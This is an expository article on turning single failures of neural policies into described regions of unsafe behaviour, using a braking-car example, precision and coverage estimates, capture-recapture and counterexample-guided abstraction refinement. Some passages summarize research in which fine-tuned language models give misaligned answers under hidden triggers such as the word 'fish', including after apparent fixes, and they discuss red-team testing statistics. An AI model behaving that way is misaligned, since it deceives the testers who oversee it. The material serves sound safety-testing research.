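# Generalizing individual failures of a neural policy into regions of unsafe behaviour

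## Policies, failures and regions of failure

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses what a system does next. For example, it might use a car's position and speed to choose a braking command, or pick a turn for an aircraft. A language model is also a policy, because it takes a text and chooses the words that follow. Engineers don't write a policy's rules by hand. They train the network to set its weights, then learn how it behaves largely by running it.

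Running a neural policy reveals unsafe behaviour one case at a time, such as a car hitting a particular obstacle at a particular speed. Generalizing that failure means describing the other situations that go wrong for the same reason, including ones nobody has tried yet. Researchers have worked on this problem in program verification, in aircraft and car testing and, more recently, in the study of language models. These fields use different vocabularies, and words like "bug" and "oracle" change meaning from paper to paper, so the terms need to be defined first.

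### The terms

A *state* records everything about a system that affects what happens next. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann treat a state as one value for each variable of a model, and a *policy* as a function from states to actions. Their networks have one output neuron per action, and the system takes the action whose neuron has the highest output. A *run* (their "path") is the sequence of states and actions produced when the system starts in some state and repeatedly takes the policy's chosen action and moves to the next state.

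An *unsafe condition* is something that must never happen. Often it concerns a single state, such as a car touching a wall. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) states safety requirements over the whole run. One of its examples requires that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally while they are less than 100 feet apart vertically. A single run that violates such a requirement is enough to show that the system does not meet it. That run is a counterexample, and much of the testing literature is about finding one quickly.

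The *oracle* decides whether a run failed. For the two aircraft, it is a short program that compares numbers, and it can also measure how severe a failure is. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called robustness, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it, with more negative values indicating worse violations. Other oracles report only whether the run failed. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing the failures of AI agents, relies on a checker that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A person reading transcripts can also be an oracle.

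A *failure* is a situation from which the policy's behaviour leads to the unsafe condition, so the term refers to the start of the run, not the crash at its end. When chance affects the outcome, the same policy may crash in one run and not in another from the same situation. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a worst-case definition, under which a policy is unsafe in a state if any possible outcome of its actions leads to an unsafe state. For language models, which usually sample their words at random, researchers tend to report a rate of bad answers instead, and someone must then choose the rate at which a prompt counts as a failure.

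Some failures are unavoidable under any policy. To identify the avoidable ones, Jain and colleagues give each state a value under the tested policy, which is 1 if some run from that state reaches an unsafe state and 0 if none does. They then compare it with the lowest value any policy achieves there. An *avoidable failure* is a state with value 1 under the tested policy and 0 under some other policy. In their example, a car's failure may be unavoidable if an object crashes into it, but if the policy accelerates towards a wall, another policy would have stayed safe. They call an avoidable failure a "bug", and note that earlier testing work used that word for any unsafe behaviour. Their "test oracle" searches for a safe alternative policy rather than judging a run. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) uses a narrower test, which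 counts a failure as avoidable if one particular cautious policy escapes it.

States much earlier in a run can also count as avoidable failures. If the car accelerates towards the wall now, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps ago counts too, because a better policy could still have stayed safe from there. Jain and colleagues use "fault" only for an action that can take the system from a state with a safe way forward to a state without one.

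The *seed failure* is the single discovered failure from which the work begins. A *region* is a set of situations that a description picks out, such as a box of values, a formula, a text pattern or a plain sentence. A list of a thousand recorded crashes is not a region in this sense, because nobody can tell from the list whether a new situation belongs with the others.

### A braking car

The running example is simple enough to check by hand. A car drives straight towards an obstacle and cannot steer around it. The car starts at a distance d, between 0 and 100 m, with a speed v, between 0 and 30 m/s. Its learned policy keeps the speed steady until the obstacle is 40 m away and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car's maximum. The unsafe condition is that the car reaches the obstacle while still moving.

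Braking at 5 m/s² from speed v takes v²/10 metres. The policy does not brake until the car is 40 m away or closer, so a car that starts d metres away has the smaller of d and 40 metres to stop in. It crashes exactly when v²/10 exceeds that distance. When v²/10 exceeds d, no policy could have stopped the car in time.

The seed failure starts at d = 70 and v = 25. Stopping takes 62.5 m, so the crash was avoidable. In the first 0.3 seconds the car covers 7.5 m and can still stop in time. The fault is the policy's decision to hold its speed at 62.5 m, the last point from which full braking would avoid the crash. The car reaches the 40 m mark 0.9 seconds later, brakes, and hits the obstacle at 15 m/s.

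| Start distance d | Start speed v | Needed to stop | Room the policy leaves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 25 m/s | 62.5 m | 40 m | avoidable crash (the seed) |
| 70 m | 18 m/s | 32.4 m | 40 m | stops |
| 90 m | 28 m/s | 78.4 m | 40 m | avoidable crash |
| 60 m | 26 m/s | 67.6 m | 40 m | crash that no policy could avoid |
| 30 m | 18 m/s | 32.4 m | 30 m | crash that no policy could avoid |

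Unlike the reader, a tester does not know the 40 m rule. The tester has one crash, can run the car again, and may have access to the network's weights, but the number 40 does not appear in them in readable form.

### Why a list of failures is not enough

Most testing methods produce a list of individual failures. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* notes that methods that sample from a system without access to its internals find example failures but give no high-level description of them. Examples are enough for some purposes, such as showing that a car is not ready for the road, but the lack of a description becomes a problem when someone tries to repair the policy.

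Suppose an engineer responds to the seed failure by moving the braking point from 40 m to 65 m. The seed now stops with 2.5 m to spare, so the repair passes if the seed is the only test. But the policy still fails at higher speeds because, as before, its braking point doesn't depend on speed. For example, a car that starts at 90 m and 28 m/s needs 78.4 m to stop but only begins braking at 65 m, so it crashes.

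This is also common in ordinary software. *P2Patch* (2026) studied automated repair of security holes, where each repair starts from one input shown to trigger the hole. In 41% of runs, the process produced a patch that blocked the original input but not a later, different input that exploited the same vulnerability. Each bypass worked when run against the patched program. How much the bypasses differed from the original input is less certain, because that check relied partly on instructions to a model instead of on a program.

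Waymo's robotaxis and school buses are a messier but more instructive case. American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains why some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on. The software had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and afterwards it sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus and drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after a rise in such events, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had a fix by 17 November.

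The cars kept passing school buses. On 12 January 2026 one of them stopped in Austin, Texas, for a bus that was loading pupils, and sent a remote helper in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator NTSB, says that the helper answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. To a bystander this would look like the autumn failures, but it came about differently, and a fix to the priority-vehicle feature would not obviously prevent it. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the remedy was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. A query is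 not a finding, and the causes of the later incidents have not been established. Even so, "moves off because it seems to be blocking a bus" is a narrower region than "passes a stopped school bus", and fixing it gives little evidence that the wider region is safe.

Failures that remain after a fix can be even harder to find in language models. A model trained to write insecure code is known to also give harmful or hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried to correct this by training such models further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then appeared fixed on the standard test questions, but the bad answers returned when a prompt carried cues from the original training, such as a request to format the answer as Python code. Someone who tested only the standard questions would have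 wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

### Where a region can lie

A region is a set of situations, so defining a region requires choosing how to represent a situation. Papers usually represent situations as physical quantities, raw network inputs, or texts and tasks.

Physical quantities are the most convenient variables for defining regions. The braking car has two, d and v, so one can plot its failures on a sheet of paper. Corso and colleagues use something similar, the disturbances a tester may inject into a simulated environment. If the system and its environment are fixed, the disturbances determine the run, and a probability model gives the likelihood of each one in the real world. Regions in such a space have units and an engineer can read them, but they omit any factor the modeller left out. No region over d and v can represent a wet road, and no region over the positions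 of road users could have separated the January incident in Austin from the autumn ones, because an answer from a person in another state decided the January one.

Raw inputs are the numbers that enter the network. When these are already distances and speeds, as in some collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, the space is the same as before. When they are pixels, the space is very different. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network whose accuracy on handwritten digits falls from 96.5% to 20% when the images are foggy. They draw a straight line in pixel space from a clean image to its foggy copy. Every point on the line is the same digit with a different amount of fog, so the line is a region with infinitely many members, and their method can provably repair a network on all of them at once. It does so by reducing the line to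 a finite number of key points, which works for networks built from piecewise-linear functions and is practical for regions of one or two dimensions. A more basic limit of pixel regions is that a small box around one photograph contains slightly altered copies of it, but a picture of the same obstacle from a metre further left will usually fall far outside the box.

Texts and tasks have no axes, so a region of them is usually described in a sentence. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The paper describes the trigger as sea-related contexts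 or the word "fish". A program can check for the word, but a human or machine reader has to judge whether a context is sea-related, and two readers may disagree about a question on canal boats. *ProbeAgent* distinguishes between a sentence that states a shared error, which a judge applies to failures already on record, and each failure's trigger, which is the condition in the task under which the error arises. Only the trigger describes a region, because only a condition like this can pick out tasks the agent has not yet attempted.

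The language used to describe a region matters as much as the space. Vinzent and colleagues describe sets of states with linear constraints, which compare weighted sums of variables. When their method has to separate two states that the network treats differently, it adds the simplest kind of constraint, a bound on one variable. For the braking car, this language can express part of the answer exactly, because every start above 20 m/s ends in a crash and "v > 20" is a single constraint. It cannot express the line between avoidable and unavoidable crashes, because v²/10 = d is a curve. Boxes can only approximate the curve with a staircase, and slanted straight edges come closer but never match it exactly. If someone adds the stopping distance v²/10 to the model as its own variable, the same boundary becomes a linear comparison of two variables.

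The tester has found a single crash, at 70 m and 25 m/s, and many descriptions contain it. "Between 69 and 71 m, and between 24 and 26 m/s" contains only avoidable crashes but covers very little. "Faster than 20 m/s" contains only crashes, but no policy could have prevented some of them. "Further away than 60 m" includes many cars that stop without trouble. "Faster than 20 m/s, with v²/10 no greater than d" is exactly the set of avoidable crashes, but one crash is not enough evidence to justify it yet. The tester has to decide what else to call unsafe, and on what grounds.

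## Precision and coverage

The descriptions that fit the car's seed failure differ in how many safe situations they take in and how many failures they leave out. *Precision* falls when a region takes in situations that the policy handles safely. *Coverage* falls when a region leaves out situations in which the policy fails. If F stands for "the situation is a failure" and R for "the situation lies in the region", both are conditional probabilities:

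precision = P(F | R)

coverage = P(R | F)

Precision is the chance that a situation in the region fails. Coverage, usually called recall in machine learning, is the chance that a failing situation lies in the region. A region drawn tightly around one crash has perfect precision but almost no coverage. The whole space has perfect coverage, but its precision equals the policy's overall failure rate. Both measures also depend on whether F includes all failures or only avoidable ones.

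### The car's figures

The braking car can start at any distance d up to 100 m and any speed v up to 30 m/s, which gives a rectangle with an area of 3,000 units. If every start is equally likely, the probability of a region is its area divided by 3,000. At 40 m and beyond, every start above 20 m/s ends in a crash, which gives 60 × 10 = 600 units. Below 40 m, the car crashes when v²/10 exceeds d, which adds about 667 units, for a total of about 1,267. No policy could prevent a crash where v²/10 exceeds d, and those starts fill 900 units across the whole rectangle, so about 367 units of crashes were avoidable.

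| Region | Area | Share that crashes | Share that is an avoidable crash | Coverage of avoidable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d 69 to 71, v 24 to 26 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| d 70 to 100, v 20 to 26 | 180 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| d at least 40, v above 20 | 600 | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| v above 20 | 1,000 | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| d above 60 | 1,200 | 33% | 27% | 87% |

Engineers who read "v above 20" as a list of the policy's mistakes would spend nearly two thirds of their effort on starts that no policy could survive, although a tester whose oracle only reports crashes would see no flaw in it. The larger box contains only the policy's mistakes, but it misses half of them because it stops at 26 m/s and excludes distances below 70 m.

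### Which situations count, and how much

Researchers often choose to treat all starting states as equally likely. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define a network's violation rate as the share of its permitted inputs that break a safety rule. Their exact method keeps halving the input space until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. In a toy example it counts 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%, which they interpret as the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) also samples starting states uniformly, but it tries to enlarge the volume of the region in which a policy stays safe.

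Real cars don't start from uniformly distributed distances and speeds, and a different distribution can change a region's precision and coverage even when the policy and the region stay the same. Suppose speeds stay uniform but the car drives on open roads, where obstacles first come into view at 80 to 100 m. The region "d at least 40, v above 20" then has a precision of 96% for avoidable crashes. On winding roads, where obstacles come into view at 40 to 60 m, the region's precision is 23%, because most of those fast cars were already too close to stop. The box from 70 to 100 m covers 63% of avoidable crashes on the open roads and none on the winding ones.

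The calculation can use probability instead of volume if someone can supply a distribution over inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) take such a distribution as given and compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe. Getting the distribution is harder, because a policy helps determine which states it meets, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Driving logs from before a repair may therefore misrepresent the states that the repaired car meets.

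An attacker picks situations on purpose. Suppose a safety system takes over from the policy whenever the car is inside the 70 to 100 m box. An attacker can start the car at 60 m and 22 m/s, where it needs 48.4 m to stop and the policy leaves it only 40 m. The box's coverage against that attacker is zero. Kaur (2026) makes the general point about safety tests of language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate under another, since every failure could sit in a part of the space that the test almost never samples. Kaur also found that prompts in two standard attack benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

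### Two other meanings of coverage

Work on explaining individual predictions often uses the words "precision" and "coverage" together, but coverage has a different meaning there than it does here. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain a single decision of a model with an if-then rule. To explain why a model labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, their method makes variants of the sentence by swapping words for similar ones of the same grammatical type. It starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, running the model on variants that satisfy each candidate rule. A rule such as "contains *not* and *bad*" qualifies if, with high confidence, at least 95% of those variants keep the positive label. The method then selects the qualifying rule with the highest coverage, which they define as the share of all variants that the rule applies to. *MAnchors* (2025),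 a faster version that reuses earlier rules, keeps this definition.

In the notation above, that is P(R), and failures don't enter into it. "v above 20" applies to 33% of the car's starts, contains 79% of its crashes and contains all of the avoidable ones. Bayes' rule connects the quantities:

coverage of failures = precision × P(R) / P(F)

For the larger box this gives 1 × 6% / 12.2%, or 49%, as before. High coverage in the Anchors sense means that a rule applies to a large share of inputs, which may help predict a model's behaviour, but a rule that applies to 1% of inputs could still contain every failure.

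An anchor's precision also depends on the choice of distribution. To explain why a classifier labelled an image "beagle", the method kept parts of the dog fixed and pasted other pictures over the rest, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is "quite unrealistic". The rule's precision is an average over the resulting images. Some of them showed the dog underwater or with a human body, and the classifier still labelled them "beagle".

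In searches for failures, coverage often also means the share of a list or grid that the search has filled. The "Coverage Score" in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a search has triggered, so six successful prompts could reach the maximum score. This kind of measure doesn't show how much of each cell is unsafe. If the tester in the car example divides the rectangle into cells of 10 m by 10 m/s, six cells contain avoidable crashes. These crashes make up 12% of the cell at 40 to 50 m and 100% of the cell at 90 to 100 m, but finding one crash is enough to fill either cell.

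### Estimating precision

To estimate precision, the tester draws new situations from inside the region, runs the policy on each and counts the failures. Suppose every one of n tests fails. If safe situations really made up a share q of the region, the tester would have missed them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

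q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

If ten situations sampled from a region all end in failure, up to 26% of the situations in that region could still be safe, at 95% confidence. If a hundred out of a hundred fail, that limit drops to about 3%. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the region or on how rare failures are elsewhere, so estimating precision takes few samples. Safety testers use the same formula with the outcomes swapped. Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%.

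The tests have to be independent, and often they aren't. A tester might write ten prompt templates and fill in each one ten ways. Answers within a template tend to be similar, and if their correlation is 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur describes makes the hundred prompts equivalent to about 53 independent ones. The upper limit on the share of safe situations then rises from 3% to roughly 5–6%. Kaur is stricter when human attackers adapt each attempt to the last reply, and counts a hundred such attempts as one trial.

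The tests used to find a region can't also be used to estimate its failure rate. A tester who tries fifty candidate regions and keeps the one with the most crashes has selected partly for luck, and only new runs inside that region can show how much luck inflated the crash rate.

### Estimating coverage

Tests inside a region can't find failures outside it. Calculating coverage requires P(F), the failure rate over the whole space, and this rate is low for a good policy.

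The direct way to measure coverage is to sample situations from the whole space until enough of them fail, then count how many of those failures the region contains. If there are 20 failures and all lie inside the region, its coverage is at least 86% at 95% confidence. But if one situation in 10,000 fails, finding 20 failures takes about 200,000 runs.

Testing only outside the region is of limited help. Suppose a region contains one situation in a thousand and all of its members fail. By Kaur's figures, it takes 2,995 clean tests to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. If the tester runs that many outside the region and sees no failures, there could still be about as many failures outside as inside, so the guaranteed coverage is only about 50%.

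Most testers therefore use searches that steer towards failures, which biases the count because each search finds some kinds of failure more readily than others. If a tester builds a region from one search's failures and then checks its coverage on more failures from the same search, the coverage will look higher than it is. The tester needs to check it on failures found independently of that search.

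*Capture-recapture* uses two such searches to estimate how many failures both have missed. Biologists invented it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of a later catch carry marks. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, set out the simplest form, in which two catches of n₁ and n₂ animals with m in common give

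N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search finds n₁ = 40 failures, another finds n₂ = 30, and m = 12 are on both lists. The first list contains 12 of the 30 failures on the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all failures, there are about 100 in total. A version of this estimate that corrects for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 97.

The two searches have found 58 different failures out of an estimated 100, so around 42 remain unknown. A region that contains 50 of the 58 known failures covers 86% of them. But anywhere from none to all of the unknown failures could also lie inside it, so if the estimate of 100 is correct, the region covers between 50% and 92% of all failures.

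Two searches of a continuous space will almost never hit exactly the same point, so the tester must decide when two failures count as the same. The criterion might be that they fall in the same small grid cell or have the same cause. The estimate then counts cells or causes, and gives a cause that arises every day the same weight as one that arises once a year. Matching too loosely inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, while false alarms make it too high. If a quarter of the second list isn't real, and the first list contains only real failures, the estimate is a third too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which discusses using the method to count links between mathematical results, gives the identity for this case, in which the estimate is multiplied by the reciprocal of the second list's precision.

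A related method needs only one random test campaign. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats kinds of program behaviour as species and uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next test will show a new one. If three kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 random tests, that chance is about 3 in 1,000. The estimate is useful for deciding when to stop testing, but it doesn't show how many rare kinds are left.

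### Shared blind spots

The two-list formula assumes that failures found by one search are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Suppose there are 200 failures, and 100 of them lie on icy roads that neither search simulates. The lists still contain 40 and 30 failures with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100, and the tester cannot tell from the lists that it leaves out half the failures.

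The dependence is usually only partial. Some failures are easy to find and turn up on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected separately. The median estimates were consistently too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, had median errors of 5% to 16%. This is decent evidence that the method can work with several searchers, but it comes from eight document inspections, which are very different from searches for failures in a neural policy.

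Two language models searching for failures are likely to miss some of the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, but it was higher between more accurate models, including models from different companies.

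Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They use a standard formula for how often both go wrong, which applies equally well to two searches. If the searches miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all failures, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

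If there are 100 real failures and two searches find 40 and 30 of them, the searches share 12 finds when their misses are independent. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements of claims from their internal activations and found that the errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If the two searches were correlated to these degrees, they would share about 20 or 18 finds, and the tester would estimate about 60 or 67 failures instead of 100. Using models from different families rather than the same one would therefore recover less than a fifth of the shortfall. Searches for unsafe behaviour may not have the same correlations as judgements of claims, but these figures show that a moderate correlation can make the estimate much too low.

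A third search helps because the tester can then model the dependence between each pair of searches. The calculation still has to assume no dependence among all three beyond what the pairs explain, as *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* notes.

The kind of search a tester adds seems to matter more than the number of searches. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions of AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. Two of the records came through relays that the experiment shut down together, and a third came from the state of the system at the end. With all three, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 runs whose data failed integrity checks. With only the two relayed logs, it did so in 10 of the 277. In a separate simulation, Theodoro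 made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record could not capture. The interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, though it was hardly any wider. In a failure search, something like incident reports from real use would serve as the end-state record, since they don't depend on what a simulator includes.

Another way to measure coverage is to plant failures and count how many a search finds. Briand and colleagues trace this method to the 1970s, along with the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. A search that finds 90% of the planted failures may therefore find a far smaller share of the real ones.

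### Deciding what to include

Widening a region usually raises its coverage and lowers its precision, so the tester has to decide when a doubtful area belongs in it. Take a small cell in which a share p of situations are failures. Let c_false be the cost of including a situation that is not a failure, and c_miss the cost of leaving out one that is. Including the cell costs (1 − p) × c_false per situation on average, and leaving it out costs p × c_miss. Including it is cheaper when

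p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

How often the cell comes up makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides equally. Kaur applies the same reasoning to releasing a language model. If an unsafe release would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no more than 1 to 100.

In the car's six cells above 20 m/s and from 40 m outwards, 12%, 34%, 55%, 74%, 92% and 100% of starts end in avoidable crashes, in order of increasing distance. No starts in the other cells do. Where the unsafe region begins then depends only on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed crash.

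| Costs | Include cells above | Resulting region (v above 20) | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a false inclusion costs nine times a miss | 90% | d 80 to 100 | 96% | 52% |
| equal | 50% | d 60 to 100 | 80% | 87% |
| a miss costs nine times a false inclusion | 10% | d 40 to 100 | 61% | 100% |

The tester can only estimate these shares. A cell with two crashes in three tests might have a true share of 20% or 95%, and extra tests help most in cells near the threshold. The rule also assumes that leaving a cell out doesn't change how often its situations arise. An attacker who learns where the region ends will seek out the cells outside it, including those the tester left out because only 5% of their situations fail. The tester then has to check whether the attacker can reach any failure outside the region, instead of minimising the average harm from a miss.

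No single trade-off suits every use. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses unsafe regions to build a safety constraint for robots that navigate on water. The method tolerates counting some safe water as unsafe, because the opposite mistake could cause a collision. A tester who reports a defect to engineers has reason to be stricter, since every false inclusion wastes the engineers' time and makes them less likely to trust the next report. When harmful requests to a chatbot are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless, even if the filter seldom makes a mistake. A tester who needs regions for several of these uses is better off keeping the estimated failure share of each cell and using those estimates to draw a different region for each use.

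## Abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement

So far the tester has drawn cells by hand and estimated each one's failure share by running the car. With a model of how the car moves, a program can instead prove that every start in a cell is safe, or that every start in it fails. The methods come from *model checking*, in which a program examines all possible runs of a circuit or software rather than just a sample of them. The main obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with every extra variable and is infinite for the car because distance and speed are continuous. Model checkers therefore often work on an *abstraction*, a simplified model that treats many states as one.

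### Grouping states by predicates

A *predicate* is a condition that is either true or false of a state, such as "v above 20". *Predicate abstraction* puts two states in the same cell if they agree on every chosen predicate, so k predicates give up to 2ᵏ cells. The abstraction has a step from cell A to cell B if at least one state in A can move to at least one state in B. Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, calls this an existential abstraction, because the existence of one such pair is enough. Likewise, a start cell contains at least one start state, and an unsafe cell contains at least one unsafe state.

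If the abstraction has no path from a start cell to an unsafe cell, then no real run reaches an unsafe state. Every real step creates an abstract step between the two cells it connects, so replacing each state of an unsafe run with the cell that contains it would give a path from a start cell to an unsafe cell.

Some abstract paths match no real run, because one step can enter a cell at one state and the next can leave it from another. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic light that turns from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow share a cell called "go", the abstraction has a step from "go" to itself, since green turns to yellow. The abstraction therefore contains a run that stays on "go" forever, although the real light always turns red again. An abstract path that violates the requirement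 but matches no real run is called a *spurious counterexample*.

### The refinement loop

Clarke and colleagues published counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) in 2000, and the name now refers to a family of methods. The loop starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail only where a spurious counterexample shows that detail is missing.

1. Build a first abstraction. Clarke and colleagues take their predicates from the requirement and from the conditions under which the program branches.
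2. Search the abstraction for a path from a start cell to an unsafe cell. If there is none, the system is safe and the loop ends.
3. If there is a path, check whether a real run follows it. Take all the real starts in the first cell, work out every state they can reach in one step, keep those that lie in the second cell, and continue along the path. If some states are left at the end, the counterexample is real, and the loop reports it and ends.
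4. If no states are left at some point, the counterexample is spurious. Split the last cell that real runs could reach, so that the path disappears, and return to step 2.

The split in step 4 has to separate two groups of states, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call dead-end states and bad states in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the longer 2003 version. Real runs following the path reach the dead-end states but cannot continue along it from there. The bad states have a step to the next cell on the path, which is why the path exists in the abstraction, but no real run following the path reaches them. Any remaining states in the cell are irrelevant and can go on either side.

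### A false crash

In the braking car example, we can keep the model small by treating a run from 40 m or further as two steps. The car first drives to the 40 m mark at constant speed, then brakes until it stops or hits the obstacle. We consider only starts with d at least 40 m and v at most 15 m/s. These are all safe, because even at 15 m/s the car needs only 22.5 of its 40 metres to stop.

Suppose the first abstraction leaves out speed and records only the stage of the run: approaching, at the mark, stopped or crashed. It contains a step from "at the mark" to "crashed", because a car that passes the mark at 25 m/s crashes. The search in step 2 therefore finds a path from "approaching" through "at the mark" to "crashed". In step 3, runs from the real starting states reach the mark at 15 m/s or less and none of them crash, so the counterexample is spurious. The loop then has to split the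 cell "at the mark". The dead-end states in this cell have speeds up to 15 m/s, the bad states have speeds above 20 m/s, and the states with speeds in between are irrelevant.

One way to find a predicate for the split is to work backwards from the end of the path. The *weakest precondition* of a step is the exact condition that must hold before it for a given condition to hold after it. For the car not to crash while braking, v²/10 must be at most 40, so v must be at most 20. Driving to the mark doesn't change the speed, so v must also be at most 20 at the start. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems*, König, Rensink and colleagues (2025) first check whether every start meets the condition. If so, the counterexample is spurious, and they add the conditions to the abstraction as new predicates.

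With "v above 20" as a predicate, every start lies in the cell "approaching, at most 20 m/s". From there the abstraction leads only to "at the mark, at most 20 m/s" and then to "stopped". There is no path to a crash, so the loop has proved that these starts are safe. The proof covers more than the tester asked, because it applies to the whole start cell, which contains every start from 40 m or further at up to 20 m/s.

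A *Craig interpolant* is another source of predicates. Splitting the false run at the 40 m mark gives two conditions. Under the first, the car starts at no more than 15 m/s and keeps its speed until the mark. Under the second, the car crashes after passing the mark, so its speed there is above 20 m/s. These conditions contradict each other. An interpolant is a third condition that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only the variables they share, here the speed v at the mark. "v at most 20" qualifies, but so does any other limit from 15 to 20, such as "v at most 17".

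On a longer path, the method Rümmer describes computes one interpolant for each point. Each interpolant follows from the previous one and the step between them, and the last contradicts the unsafe condition. Adding them all as predicates removes every abstract path of that length to an unsafe state, though longer or shorter ones may remain. Programs usually extract interpolants from a proof that the false run is impossible, so the interpolants tend to leave out details the proof didn't use.

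That helps when proving safety but is a drawback when describing failures. Any limit from 15 to 20 m/s proves that the slow starts are safe. But among starts at 40 m or further, all of those above 20 m/s crash, compared with 77% of those above 17 and 67% of those above 15. Clarke and colleagues' original method separated the dead-end states from the bad ones directly, without weakest preconditions or interpolants, and grouped the irrelevant states with the bad ones to save computing time. For the car, this would give "v above 15", which proves safety just as well but has the lowest precision of the three limits.

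### Where the loop stops

CEGAR generalizes only from false counterexamples, because the first real one ends the loop. In the example, it turned a single false crash into a condition that rules out every false crash of the same kind.

This suited the engineers for whom Clarke and colleagues designed the method. Their largest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, their tool found a previously unnoticed error. A single run that exposes such an error is useful to a chip designer, who can trace it to a mistake in the design. But a tester who already has a seed failure gains little from a method that can at best find another failure.

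König and colleagues had to generalize from the failure in their example themselves. They modelled linked lists as graphs in which a loop marks the last item, and asked whether adding items could ever produce a malformed list. The first run found a real failure that started from an item with two loops. They realised that they had forgotten to rule out such items, added that condition by hand, and ran the method again. This time the method found a spurious counterexample, refined the abstraction and proved the system safe. The weakest precondition from the first run already provided a basis for defining a region, because every start that violates it can fail along the same path. Methods that use logic to enlarge a real failure build on this.

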